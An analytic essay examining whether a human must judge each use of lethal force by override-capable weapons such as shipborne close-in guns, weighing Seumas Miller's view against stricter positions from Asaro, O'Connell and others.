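# Must a human judge each use of lethal force by a weapon that humans can override?

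## The weapons, the terms and the claim

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, usually a fast-firing gun steered by its own radar, as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Normally, a human operator targets and fires at each incoming missile or plane. When more arrive than one person can handle, the operator can switch the system to an automatic mode, in which a computer chooses the targets and fires at them. The operator can stop it with an override switch. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) gives this description in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* and adds that the United States and more than two dozen other militaries field these systems. Weapons with similar functions have existed for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American policy group, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air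 and missile defence system. Each can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

When the gun destroys a missile, it kills nobody. When it destroys a crewed aircraft, the pilot dies because a computer classified the aircraft as a threat, perhaps before any human had considered that aircraft in particular. The operator could have stopped the gun and did not. Philosophers disagree about whether this is morally acceptable because they disagree about whether a human must judge each use of lethal force or whether, in some circumstances, the power to stop the weapon is enough human involvement.

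The US Department of Defense (DoD) addressed the ship's situation in its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which a new version replaced in 2023. The 2012 directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets when defending crewed platforms and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but the weapons could not select humans as targets. This exception does not settle the ethics of the pilot's case, because the gun selects the aircraft and the pilot dies inside it.

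### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary sorts weapons by where a human stands in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2016), in *Shooting to Kill*, defines three kinds:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon cannot deliver lethal force unless a human operator decides that it shall.
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can deliver lethal force without such a decision, but the operator can override it.
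- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon cannot be overridden by anyone once its operators have programmed and activated it.

Miller uses "programming" a weapon to mean at least selecting an individual target or a type of target and entering it into the system. "Activating" the weapon means starting the process that ends in a strike. Humans are therefore involved at the start even with an out-of-the-loop weapon, but no one can then call off the strike.

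The terms describe how a weapon is used, not the hardware itself. The ship's gun is an in-the-loop weapon while the operator fires it and an on-the-loop weapon in automatic mode. Miller (2025) explains that engineers can design one weapon to run in any of the three ways, and commanders can choose among them before an engagement. A weapon can also be used with more human involvement than it technically needs. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves and which the company has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, however, the operator must make the final call on whether to attack, which makes the drone an in-the-loop weapon in that use.

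Circumstances can also change a weapon's mode. If the radio link to a distant drone fails, its supervisor can no longer override it, and if the drone goes on choosing targets, it has become an out-of-the-loop weapon. DoD's 2012 directive required weapons on unmanned platforms that normally strike only what an operator has selected to be built so that they would not start selecting their own targets after losing communications. By contrast, Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit), which can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator involved.

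People in this debate define "autonomous" differently. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. It expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Miller reserves the word, strictly used, for out-of-the-loop weapons. The ship's gun in automatic mode is therefore autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not under Miller's, and a call to ban "autonomous weapons" may or may not cover it. Just Security finds no settled meaning for the term and reports that the White House has ordered a review of the Pentagon directive. The loop terms are less likely to confuse readers, as long as they are read strictly.

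### Approval, veto and judgement

Many authors and states say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what this requires, partly because "control" can mean approving a strike, being able to stop it, or judging whether it is justified.

To approve a strike is to decide that it will go ahead when it otherwise would not. A veto, or override, is the power to stop a strike or a whole engagement that the weapon would otherwise carry out, even if nobody ever uses that power. A morally informed judgement is a reasonably reliable human judgement, made with enough time and information, about whether a particular use of force is morally justified.

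Judgment, approval and a veto can each occur without the others. An operator who trusts the screen and presses the fire button at every prompt approves each strike without judging any of them. A pilot who weighs a target carefully and then launches a missile that nobody can recall has judged and approved the strike but cannot veto it after launch. An officer who stands at the override switch while forty aircraft close on the ship has a veto but very likely no chance to judge any single aircraft.

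In a slow engagement, a supervisor may examine each target that the weapon has chosen, conclude that the strike is justified, and decide not to override it. The weapon does not wait for permission, but a human has still judged every strike. Someone who insists on a human judgement before each use of force therefore has no objection to this use of an on-the-loop weapon. They object to uses in which nobody makes those judgements. An observer may find it hard to tell the two kinds of use apart, because in both the weapon fires without the human intervening.

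American policy already treats judgement and approval as separate matters. The US Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators often say it does. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) also separates judgement from the veto. It urges the department to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This policy advice doesn't prove any ethical claim, but it does show that knowing someone can stop a weapon leaves open whether anyone has judged its use of force.

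### What a judgement is about, and how much it covers

A delivery of lethal force is one strike on one target, and an engagement may contain many deliveries. If twelve aircraft attack a ship and its gun shoots down all twelve, that is one engagement and twelve deliveries. The each-use requirement is the alleged moral requirement that a human make a morally informed judgement before every delivery. In this example, a human would have to make twelve judgements, though some might take very little time.

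A human makes a prior judgement before or while activating the weapon, deciding which targets, places and times are acceptable. Miller (2025) makes a related distinction between choosing targets before a mission, such as all enemy combatants in a given area, and recognising during the mission that a particular person is an enemy combatant in that area. A prior judgement can settle the choice of targets, but it can only set the criteria for recognising them.

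Designers can build some of a prior judgement into the weapon as limits. The 2023 version of the American directive, DoD's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further operator input. It can still be unclear which targets a human's selection covers. The Pentagon counts a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it strikes a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that a scout aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the original selection still applies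 to each tank.

Three principles of just war theory, the main tradition of thought about the ethics of war, supply the content of these judgements:

- Discrimination forbids targeting civilians: an air force that bombs a residential district to frighten the enemy into surrender violates it.
- Necessity permits only the force that the military aim needs: an army that shells a village to take a hill which the enemy has already abandoned violates it.
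- Proportionality forbids causing civilian harm that is excessive beside the military gain: a raid on a munitions factory violates it if the bombs would kill hundreds of people living nearby and stop production for a day.

The first and last examples adapt a pair of cases from Leveringhaus's *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) and differ in intention. The first air force uses civilian deaths as its means. The other air force would still destroy the factory if nobody were near it, so the question in its case is how much unintended harm the gain can justify.

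Miller argues that nobody can apply the three principles one at a time, or to one strike in isolation. Whether a risk to civilians is acceptable depends partly on whether the attack is necessary, which depends on what the attack contributes to the battle and what the battle contributes to the war. Bombing from the air may kill more civilians today than an advance on foot would, but if it wins the battle decisively, it may spare civilians in later battles. So a morally informed judgement about a single strike can draw on facts far beyond the target on the screen. Advocates of different positions can cite this, because it makes the judgement look like one that only a human could make but also suggests that the person watching the screen may be badly placed to make all of it.

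### The claim and its two readings

Miller claims that using a human-on-the-loop weapon can be morally permissible even if no human makes a morally informed judgement before each delivery of lethal force, provided that the circumstances do not demand one. Because the claim is only about what can be permissible, one sound example would establish it, however many bad uses of such weapons there are. The claim does not cover weapons that nobody can override, which Miller wants prohibited.

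The sentence has two readings, which differ on what the override does. On the strong reading, the power to override removes the requirement that a human judge each strike, because someone can stop any of them. On the weak reading, that requirement is absent in some circumstances for other reasons, and the override makes it acceptable to use the weapon in those circumstances.

Both readings permit a ship's captain to put the gun in automatic mode when an enemy squadron is closing in on the open sea, far from any civilian traffic. On the strong reading, nobody has to judge each aircraft because an officer can override the gun. On the weak reading, nobody has to because there are no civilians nearby and the squadron is plainly hostile, and the officer is there in case the situation changes or the gun malfunctions. Suppose the ship is instead in a strait that airliners cross every few minutes.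 On the strong reading, there is still no need to judge each aircraft, as long as the switch works and the officer can use it. On the weak reading, a human must now judge each one, even with an officer at the switch, because the conditions that made this unnecessary no longer hold.

Miller's wording favours the weak reading. His 2016 conditions list the override and the absence of the requirement separately, and his 2025 article includes a case in which an operator could physically stop the weapon but a judgement is still morally required. The strong reading still deserves attention, because anyone who defends a weapon simply by citing its off switch relies on that reading.

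An objection can refute one reading without refuting the other. Suppose a critic argues that merely being able to stop a strike is neither a judgement about it nor a substitute for one. If the critic is right, the strong reading fails. The weak reading survives, because it does not treat the override as a substitute. Suppose instead the critic argues that soldiers owe a human judgement to every person they kill, enemy combatants included, wherever the killing happens. This denies the weak reading's basic claim that some circumstances don't require a human judgement. A defender of the strong reading could accept the critic's principle as the normal rule and reply that a working override lifts it.

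Evidence that supervisors react too slowly to stop anything would damage both readings. On the strong reading, a human would again have to judge each use of force. On the weak reading, that requirement would still not apply, but the use of the weapon would lose the safeguard that was supposed to make it acceptable. Defenders of the weak reading must also explain to those with more permissive views why the weapon needs an override at all if the circumstances already make separate judgements unnecessary.

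Writers on this question take four positions. Miller holds that an override together with a prior judgement can be enough. Stricter authors require a human judgement for each use of lethal force, while more permissive ones accept a prior judgement even for a weapon that nobody can override. Others make the requirement depend on the weapon, the target and the place, so a ship's gun at sea and a drone over a town may fall under different rules. They disagree largely about three questions: what a power to override contributes when nobody uses it, whether one judgement can cover many strikes, and whether supervisors can override the weapon in time.

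## The view that an override and a prior judgement can be enough

Miller's view lies between those of stricter and more permissive authors. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's work on autonomous weapons, notes that people often frame humans on the loop as a middle ground. Whether this middle ground is defensible depends on the conditions for using such weapons. Miller set out his conditions in 2016 and revised them in 2025, changing what he says about the hardest case.

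### The 2016 conditions

In his 2016 book, Miller argues that the lethal use of a human-on-the-loop weapon is permissible in principle, and that its operator, perhaps jointly with others, is morally responsible for the killing. Both claims assume that a human operator has programmed and activated the weapon. They also assume that one of the following is true:

- The operator can override every strike, and has enough time and information to make a morally informed, reasonably reliable judgement about each one.
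- The operator can override every strike, and there is no moral requirement to make such a judgement on each occasion.

The first option fits slow engagements. It requires only that the operator be able to judge each strike, so an operator who has plenty of time but spends it daydreaming still meets the requirement. Stricter authors would object to that, but they disagree with Miller mainly about the second option.

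That option joins two separate conditions, and a little logic shows why this matters. Let O mean that the operator can override every strike, J that the operator can judge every strike, and R that morality requires a judgement on every strike. Setting aside programming and activation, Miller's conditions come to this:

O and (J or not R)

The part in brackets is equivalent to "if R, then J". The operator must always be able to stop the weapon and, wherever morality requires a judgement on each strike, must also be able to make one. On the strong reading of Miller's claim, the power to override removes the requirement, so O alone makes R false. The brackets would then add nothing, and Miller could have written just "O". He evidently thinks that time and information can matter even when the override works, which is the weak reading. On that reading, something other than the override has to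 explain why R is sometimes false.

### The ship and the squadron

In Miller's example, a squadron of crewed aircraft attacks a warship at sea in wartime, with no civilians in the area. He offers the case as an illustration and doesn't argue that the requirement is absent in it, so readers have to infer the reasons from its features.

The most important feature is that there are no civilians the gun could kill, whichever aircraft it targets. A commander can therefore settle most questions of discrimination and proportionality for the whole engagement at once. The aircraft are also taking part in a single attack, so evidence that the leading pilot is hostile is evidence about the others, and destroying any of them helps to save the ship. Because this is a war, Miller's view also applies. He holds that in war, considerations arising from collective military aims often "outweigh, or otherwise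 render irrelevant" those about individuals. If he is right, the officers mainly have to decide whether to repel the squadron and don't face a new moral question about each pilot.

The case would be different without these features. If the squadron were flying past at a distance, someone would have to decide whether it was attacking at all. If allied aircraft were in the same sky, an error could kill allies even if no civilian was at risk. Miller acknowledges in his 2025 article that the weapon might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's.

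The enemy pilots' lives also count, according to Miller, because proportionality as a moral principle covers enemy combatants as well as civilians and one's own forces. The philosopher David Killoren, reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, raises a related problem for Miller's theory of self-defence. The theory holds that someone who tries to kill you without justification suspends his right not to be killed by you, even if you could easily save yourself in some other way. Killoren imagines a scrawny philosopher attacking a professional boxer, who could walk away. Miller agrees that the boxer should normally spare the philosopher, but for reasons such as mercy or the effects on the philosopher's family. Killoren thinks this leaves out the wrong that the boxer would do to the philosopher himself by killing him unnecessarily.

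Killoren's point applies to a pilot who has dropped his bombs into the sea and turned for home, though Killoren does not discuss ships or guns. A commander who judged the squadron as a whole a minute earlier could not have taken this into account. The point doesn't refute Miller's example, since Miller does not justify killing in war by self-defence alone, but it suggests that pilots in one squadron can come to differ in ways that matter, even when no civilians are nearby.

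### The single attacker

In a footnote to the ship example, Miller considers a kamikaze pilot or a suicide bomber. There is one attacker, on one occasion, and too little time for a reliable judgement. For autonomous weapons to be permissible, he says, at least three conditions would have to hold:

1. Designers have built clear-cut criteria for identifying and attacking targets into the weapon, and people use it only in narrowly defined circumstances.
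2. Humans have made a morally informed judgement beforehand about those criteria and circumstances.
3. The operator can override the weapon.

He also assumes that someone can switch the weapon off, which nobody can do with the germs from a biological weapon. He must be using "autonomous" loosely here, since no weapon that is autonomous in his strict sense could meet the third condition.

In the main text, Miller says only that a human has programmed the weapon, which a careless person could do. He adds in the footnote that someone must have judged, with moral care, what the weapon should attack and where. His view therefore combines an override with a prior judgement, although in 2016 he states the need for that judgement only in this footnote.

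He also presents the single attacker as another case like the ship, in which nobody is required to judge the strike. This is hard to accept, because a judgement can matter even when there is too little time to make it. In 2005, police in London killed Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. It mattered enormously whether the officers were right about him, however urgent the situation seemed to them.

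### The three kinds of weapon in the 2025 article

In 2025, Miller put the single attacker in a category of its own and defined the override more fully. The operator can shut the weapon down, or take control of it if it malfunctions. The weapon fights much less well under human control in the combat it was designed for. Shutting it down leaves the operator's side no worse off than if nobody had activated machine control. Still, an officer who takes control of the ship's gun during a mass attack has a gun that cannot stop the attack.

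Miller (2025) applies two conditions to every human-on-the-loop weapon discussed in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI. The weapon may recognise targets by itself, but only in keeping with a selection that humans made jointly beforehand. It then attacks automatically, after a delay in which a human can override it, and only because commanders have decided to deploy a weapon of this kind. Miller explains that the delay is there in case new information arrives about the target, so the supervisor is mainly watching for a reason to reverse a decision that people have already made.

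Miller then distinguishes three kinds of weapon by what humans are able and required to judge:

1. Judgement on each strike is possible. The analyst who checks targets, the operator and their commander have enough time and information to judge whether to override.
2. There are too many attackers for humans to select and hit them successfully. Someone can still stop the weapon at any time, and in particular when it has to begin responding to what looks like a mass attack. There is no requirement to judge each attacker "separately and in succession".
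3. There is one attacker, but only the weapon can respond successfully. A human could physically stop it but could not make a reliable judgement in time about whether to do so. Morality requires such a judgement, because the strike would probably cause significant harm to civilians nearby. If the attacker is genuine and gets through, however, the loss of civilian life will be massive.

The article sometimes calls the second and third kinds "human in-the-loop" weapons. This is evidently a slip, because both can fire without a human decision.

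Miller illustrates the second kind with the ship, and the third with a kamikaze pilot or suicide bomber about to deliver a hugely destructive bomb to a city. Humans cannot judge each attacker in time in either case, yet Miller thinks that morality requires a judgement in the city case but not in the ship case. The relevant difference is whether civilians are present. Lack of time cannot be what removes the requirement, since both cases share it. Nor can the number of attackers, since a hundred bombers over a city would endanger at least as many civilians as one.

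In his formal condition for mass attacks, Miller mentions only the number of attackers. He mentions the absence of civilians later, when he discusses the risks and the ship. A commander who followed the formal condition alone could apply it to a swarm of drones over a crowded town, which is surely not what Miller wants. The condition has to include the absence of civilians, or something that protects them equally well.

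The city case does not satisfy the 2016 formula, "if R, then J", either. R is true because morality requires a judgement, and J is false because nobody can make one in time. Miller still says that deploying the weapon could be justified, but he needs a different reason from the one he has for the ship.

### Absent and outweighed requirements

If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and she releases you from the promise, you do nothing wrong by staying at home. If she hasn't released you, but you miss lunch because you are driving an injured stranger to hospital, you also act rightly, but the promise still counts. You should phone her if you can, you owe her an explanation, and a less serious reason, such as wanting to see a film, would not have been good enough. Your friend's release removes the requirement to go, whereas the stranger's need only outweighs it.

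On Miller's view, the requirement to judge each strike does not apply at sea, so the officers need no special excuse for failing to judge each aircraft. Over the city the requirement does apply, but the danger of a massacre may outweigh it. Miller does not spell out what follows, but a requirement that is outweighed ordinarily still has practical consequences. Commanders who expect to face the city case should try to avoid having to break it, perhaps by getting earlier warning or moving civilians away. A minor threat would not justify using the weapon. And if the weapon killed the wrong people, their families would have a serious complaint even if the commanders had decided correctly.

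Miller makes the city case harder by supposing that the weapon has probably identified its target wrongly. Invented figures can illustrate how one might defend using it anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an approaching aircraft carries a bomb that would kill 50,000 people, and that shooting it down would kill 200 people on board and on the ground. Holding fire would then lead to 5,000 deaths on average, and shooting would lead to 200. But there is a 90% chance that the 200 would die for nothing, and many people believe that killing people who are probably innocent is wrong even when it reduces the expected number of deaths. Miller cannot justify shooting by the expected number of deaths alone, because he rejects consequentialism, the view that consequences determine whether an act is right. He calls the case an acute dilemma and says that the correct answer, if there is one, could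 vary between military settings.

Using this distinction, stricter authors can agree that the ship's officers may switch to automatic mode but insist that the requirement to judge each use of force still applies and is only outweighed by the danger to the crew. Their view would differ from Miller's in practice if the squadron approached so slowly that an officer could judge every aircraft without endangering the ship. On the stricter view, the officers would then have to judge each aircraft, whereas on Miller's view the requirement is absent and they would wrong nobody by leaving the gun in automatic mode.

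It isn't obvious what Miller should say about this slow attack. He thinks that commanders morally ought to prefer human-in-the-loop weapons wherever they work, and one would work here. He could explain this preference by the risk of error, since a person who approves each shot might notice an allied aircraft. A stricter author will ask why the same risk doesn't require a human to judge each aircraft. Miller's best answer is probably that the risk can be high enough to make one weapon better than another, but not high enough to require a separate judgement on every strike. That is plausible, but it means the requirement is absent only if the risk is small enough, and he gives no threshold.

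### What the view excludes

Miller's preference for human-in-the-loop weapons limits his view considerably, because such weapons work in many situations where software does most of the searching. He gives the example of enemy combatants in a camouflaged vehicle in a large forest. The software finds the vehicle much faster than people could, an analyst checks close-up images to confirm that the occupants are enemy combatants, and the commander tells the operator to lock the weapon onto it. Since there is time for these steps, on Miller's view commanders should not let the weapon attack by itself with a person able only to veto the attack.

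Miller also argues that nobody should use weapons that no human can override. He claims that engineers cannot program moral principles into such weapons, and that the weapons would make it harder for their operators to follow those principles. He adds that they are unnecessary, because on-the-loop weapons are available when in-the-loop weapons are inadequate in combat. Radio jamming counts against this last claim, because an army that faces heavy jamming may have to choose between an out-of-the-loop drone and no drone.

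The view also does not apply to peacetime policing. Miller assumes that using lethal autonomous weapons for law enforcement in an orderly society would be unacceptable. The suicide bomber in his example must therefore be attacking in a theatre of war, and the view does not cover a similar bomber on a commuter train in a country at peace. He thinks human-in-the-loop weapons might be justified for targeted killings in places with serious armed conflict and no effective law enforcement if, among other things, the target's identification is certain and no civilians are nearby.

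He does not rule out weapons that learn from experience. Such a weapon may still be predictable enough if it cannot learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates away from civilians for a very important military goal. But the article endorses even the ship's case only with qualifications, saying that deployment there "could be morally justified", depending on the likely outcomes and what is at stake. Miller's policy note had said that it "seems" justified.

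### The argument and who rejects it

Miller does not set out his argument in numbered steps. A version that makes the most of his examples would be:

1. A human has to judge a strike separately only if this is needed to make sure, with reasonable reliability, that the strike is justified.
2. In some engagements it is not needed, because the facts that justify one strike justify all the others.
3. A commander can know those facts by the time the engagement begins, judge the strikes together, and limit the weapon accordingly.
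4. If the facts change or the weapon makes a mistake, a supervisor can stop it in time often enough to keep the remaining risk low.
5. No human-in-the-loop weapon would work, and the military aim is important enough to justify the remaining risk.
6. Therefore, if nothing else makes the engagement wrong, it is permissible to use a human-on-the-loop weapon in it although no human judges each strike.

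The override appears only in premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 explain why nobody has to judge each strike, so this is an argument for the weak reading.

Few philosophers seem to have replied in print to Miller's override conditions. Killoren's review concentrates on the theory of self-defence and only lists the chapter on autonomous weapons. Most of the opposition comes from people writing about autonomous weapons in general, who disagree with different parts of Miller's view.

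Stricter authors typically deny premise 1. MacIntosh, who defends using autonomous "fire-and-forget" weapons in many conditions, says opponents want human judgement at every point in a weapon's operation, especially when it is about to kill someone. Some people hold this view because they think we owe a human judgement to the person we kill. For them, the judgement does more than prevent mistakes, so even an infallible prior judgement could not replace it.

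Others doubt premises 2 and 3. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) reports an argument, which it traces to Asaro and Sharkey, that a weapon attacking unsupervised in an unstructured environment cannot adapt to morally relevant changes in its surroundings. If so, what a commander knew at the start may no longer be true when the weapon fires. The argument applies less to the ship, where an officer is supervising the gun and the sea is empty of civilians, than to a drone over a town. Authors who think the requirement depends on the weapon, target and place can therefore accept premise 2 for the ship and reject it for the drone. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds growing agreement that people can exercise the necessary judgement before deployment, but considerable disagreement about what that judgement should involve.

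More permissive authors can accept every premise, but they object to Miller's further claim that a weapon must have an override. Wood (2026) argues that users can have meaningful control over a weapon by limiting its targets and operation before deployment, even if nobody can intervene later. Someone who agrees with Wood can regard the supervisor in premise 4 as a useful precaution for the ship and still allow weapons without one.

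Premise 4 may also be false in practice. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon whose operator has the power to override it but very little time to do so, and raises the question of when she could actually use that power. If the ship's officer has two seconds before each shot but needs ten to recognise an allied aircraft, Premise 4 is false for that ship, however well the commander judged the squadron beforehand.

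## The view that a human must judge each use of lethal force

Supporters of this view require a human to judge every strike, even one on an enemy soldier in the middle of a battle. The requirement is easiest to defend in policing, and the reasons it holds there show what its supporters still have to prove about war.

### Policing and war

A police officer may not shoot a man just for belonging to a gang that kills people, but she may shoot him if he is about to kill someone and nothing less will stop him. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell describes the international rule similarly in her 2014 book chapter *Banning Autonomous Killing*. Outside armed conflict, the authorities may use only the force they need to save a human life immediately, and they may not kill innocent bystanders in the process.

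Each use of force needs its own justification, which depends on facts that exist only at the time. Suppose an officer decides to shoot a man who is holding a knife to a hostage's throat. If he drops the knife before she fires, she no longer has that reason to kill him, even though he is the same man with the same criminal record. Her superiors could have told her that morning to shoot anyone who was about to kill a hostage, but they could not have told her whether this man would be about to do so that afternoon.

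To tell whether the frightened man was going to use the knife, a machine would have to read his intentions from his posture and voice. Until a machine can do that, a human must check those facts. If a machine could do it more reliably than any officer, someone might propose leaving the decision to the machine. Human judgement doesn't guarantee a good result, because an officer can consider a particular person and still be wrong about him, as the London officers who killed Jean Charles de Menezes were.

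In war, soldiers may kill enemy combatants without warning. A soldier asleep in his barracks threatens nobody at that moment, but the enemy may still bomb the barracks. He is a target because he belongs to the opposing forces, and a commander can know that hours in advance. The reason police judge each person separately is therefore much weaker in war.

Military necessity can limit attacks even on people who are otherwise legitimate targets, according to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that O'Connell quotes. In large battles, it will rarely forbid anything that more specific rules allow, but it may be decisive when soldiers pursue selected individuals in conditions that resemble peacetime policing, such as in occupied territory. *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, a later essay by O'Connell, adds that when it is unclear which body of law applies, the stricter standard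 of human rights law governs. So if an army has controlled a town for a year and sends a drone after one man there, something close to the police standard plausibly applies.

The case of the ship and the squadron is very different from that of the town. Most of the attacking pilots are about to kill sailors, so even the police standard would allow shooting them. Police could not shoot the pilot who has dropped his bombs into the sea and turned for home, but the ship's officers generally may. Anyone who thinks that a human must still judge him separately needs a reason that does not depend on the threat he poses.

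### Asaro on delegating the authority to kill

One possible reason is that nobody has the authority to leave a killing to a machine. The philosopher Peter Asaro defended this view in 2012, three years after he helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, so someone has a duty to consider the lives at stake and make an informed decision about whether to take them.
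2. A person with this duty may pass it to another person who can bear responsibility, as a general does to a captain, but must then oversee how that person carries it out.
3. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so nobody may pass the duty to a machine.
4. When a weapon selects and attacks people by itself, its users have passed the duty to a machine.
5. Therefore, using such a weapon to kill people is wrong, however accurate the weapon is.

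Asaro supports the third premise by comparing war with the courts. A defendant can dispute whether a rule fits his case, and officials have to consider what he says. On Asaro's view, a computer that reached the right verdict more often would still not give him due process, because justice for humans has to rely on human reason. The comparison is imperfect, since an enemy pilot gets no hearing from a human gunner either. But Asaro needs only the part about officials, which is that whoever takes a life for a state must be able to consider that life and answer for the decision.

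He also demands that the person who decides have training, good information and time to deliberate. Someone who approves each target on a list without any of these may be no better than an automaton.

Critics usually attack the fourth premise. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz report two versions of this objection. The philosopher Deane Baker denies that anyone hands a weapon the decision to kill, because weapons reflect the intentions of the people who use them. Kevin Jon Heller says that autonomous weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and only carry out the targeting rules that humans have given them. Renic and Schwarz reply by citing the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who says that if designers build a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control, they have in fact delegated legal and ethical judgement to it.

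Suppose a captain sets the gun to fire for ten minutes at any aircraft that approaches the ship on an attacking course. Both sides agree that the captain has chosen the targets and the computer recognises them. Whether we call the computer's part a decision matters less than whether any of it calls for moral thought. Little of it does over an empty sea. Asaro's argument is stronger in a crowded street, where the computer would have to tell a fighter from a frightened man with a gun, which calls for a great deal of moral thought.

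Heller (2023) raises another objection, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts from fear or anger. Real soldiers do none of this reliably, and Heller expects machines eventually to follow the laws of war better than they do. Asaro replies that we make allowances for people who act under stress, but that those allowances should not become our standard for a good decision. Asaro also argues that if a machine does recognise civilians better than people can, soldiers should use it as an adviser and still make the decision themselves.

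An adviser helps only if the officer has time to take advice. When forty aircraft attack, the officer must either let the computer fire or let some of them through, however good the adviser is. Asaro could say that the requirement for human judgment is outweighed here, or he could accept an exemption. He mentions anti-missile defences and supervisory systems as borderline cases that treaty negotiators might exempt.

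Asaro says that on-the-loop weapons only appear to be a middle way, because what matters is whether a weapon selects or attacks people without deliberate human consideration. By that test, the ship's gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even though a human can override it. Elsewhere, though, he describes the duty as not letting machines start lethal force without direct human supervision and control, and an officer at the switch provides at least the supervision. A slow engagement in which the supervisor judges every strike should satisfy either wording.

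Asaro's principle is about taking human lives, so it does not cover shooting down a missile unless the wreckage is likely to fall on someone. ICRAC, which he helped to found, has used broader language. According to its paper *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, ICRAC's Berlin Statement rejects machines that decide on any "force or violence" in war, and insists that at least one human be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. Requiring accountability for every strike is a weaker demand than requiring a human to judge each one, because a captain can be responsible for twelve strikes without having judged them individually.

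### O'Connell on the moment before the strike

O'Connell argues that a human must make the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". A soldier who has the legal right to kill someone must still decide, as an act of conscience, whether to exercise it. On rare occasions, she thinks, conscience may even require a person to defy the law. But people can exercise conscience about a killing only if they know something about the circumstances in which it will happen. When the only human decision comes long before the strike, nobody is there to reconsider, and the final decision falls to a machine that nobody can hold to account.

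O'Connell suggests that states might have to refit intercontinental missiles so that someone could abort them after launch. Refitting them would have little point unless the minutes before impact were worth using to reconsider, though she doesn't herself describe the moment before a strike as a last chance to do so.

Two lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, think no new rule is necessary because humans will always build and program the weapons. O'Connell replies that they admit the human input could come long before the killing but ignore what follows from this. She says most people would agree that if someone programmed a computer months or years before an operation in which it killed, humans would no longer be meaningfully involved in the killing.

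That is a good reply to Schmitt and Thurnher, but it is less effective against Miller. The officer switches the gun to automatic mode when the aircraft are already approaching, perhaps a minute before it shoots the first one down. If a minute counts as "very near", the officer has met her requirement. A critic can also ask why nearness should matter in itself. The reason to decide late is that circumstances change, so if nothing relevant could change in that minute, deciding at the end of it would be no better than deciding at the beginning.

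A defender of O'Connell can say that nobody knows beforehand that nothing will change. The captain may have thought about allied aircraft and airliners but not about a pilot who ejects, or a radio message that the war has ended. Conscience is useful partly because it can respond to things nobody anticipated. This is an advantage of deciding late, but it is also a reason to value an officer who is watching the battle and can stop the gun. O'Connell's argument gives an override more credit than the other arguments for the each-use requirement do, provided that the officer has time to think as well as to press the switch.

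In the 2014 chapter, O'Connell leaves the details of timing to negotiators but suggests that the rule might require more time for a single enemy combatant and less for a squadron of attack drones. She would arguably allow more automation in defensive systems such as Iron Dome, which Israel uses against incoming rockets, as long as they operate on the state's own territory or on the high seas. Miller's warship is defending itself at sea, so O'Connell would probably permit its crew to use automatic mode.

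The later essay sets a stricter standard. Out of respect for human dignity, O'Connell writes, a person must be present when someone decides to take a life intentionally. She endorses four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, under which the humans in charge must have:

- full awareness of the context and situation of the specific attack
- the ability to notice unexpected changes
- the power to suspend or abort the attack
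- time to deliberate about its significance.

The ability to override the weapon is only one of Sharkey's four conditions. An officer facing a mass attack has that ability but lacks the time to deliberate, and probably isn't fully aware of the details of any particular strike. O'Connell says that the conditions amount to a ban on autonomous systems. That goes too far if "autonomous" has the Pentagon's broad meaning, because a supervisor in a slow engagement could meet all four conditions while the weapon selected and attacked the targets.

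O'Connell's proposed treaty would require a human decision shortly before any offensive use of lethal force against people or property, so unlike Asaro's principle, it would cover some strikes that kill nobody. An argument about the conscience of someone who kills can't explain why an attack on an empty fuel depot should be covered. Her later essay contains a better explanation: unpredictable weapons could start armed conflicts unlawfully, and an attack on an empty depot might do that as easily as one on a full barracks.

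### What we owe to the person killed

Asaro and O'Connell mainly discuss the duties of people who kill, while others start with the people who are killed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in a 2013 report that letting robots kill people "may denigrate the value of life itself". Three years later, he told diplomats that a machine which determines when to use force reduces humans to objects, because it cannot consider whether there is another way out and because too little deliberate human choice is involved. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes both the report and the talk, and draws out the principle that it matters how others came to decide on a person's death, not only whether the person dies. This principle applies to enemy combatants as much as to civilians.

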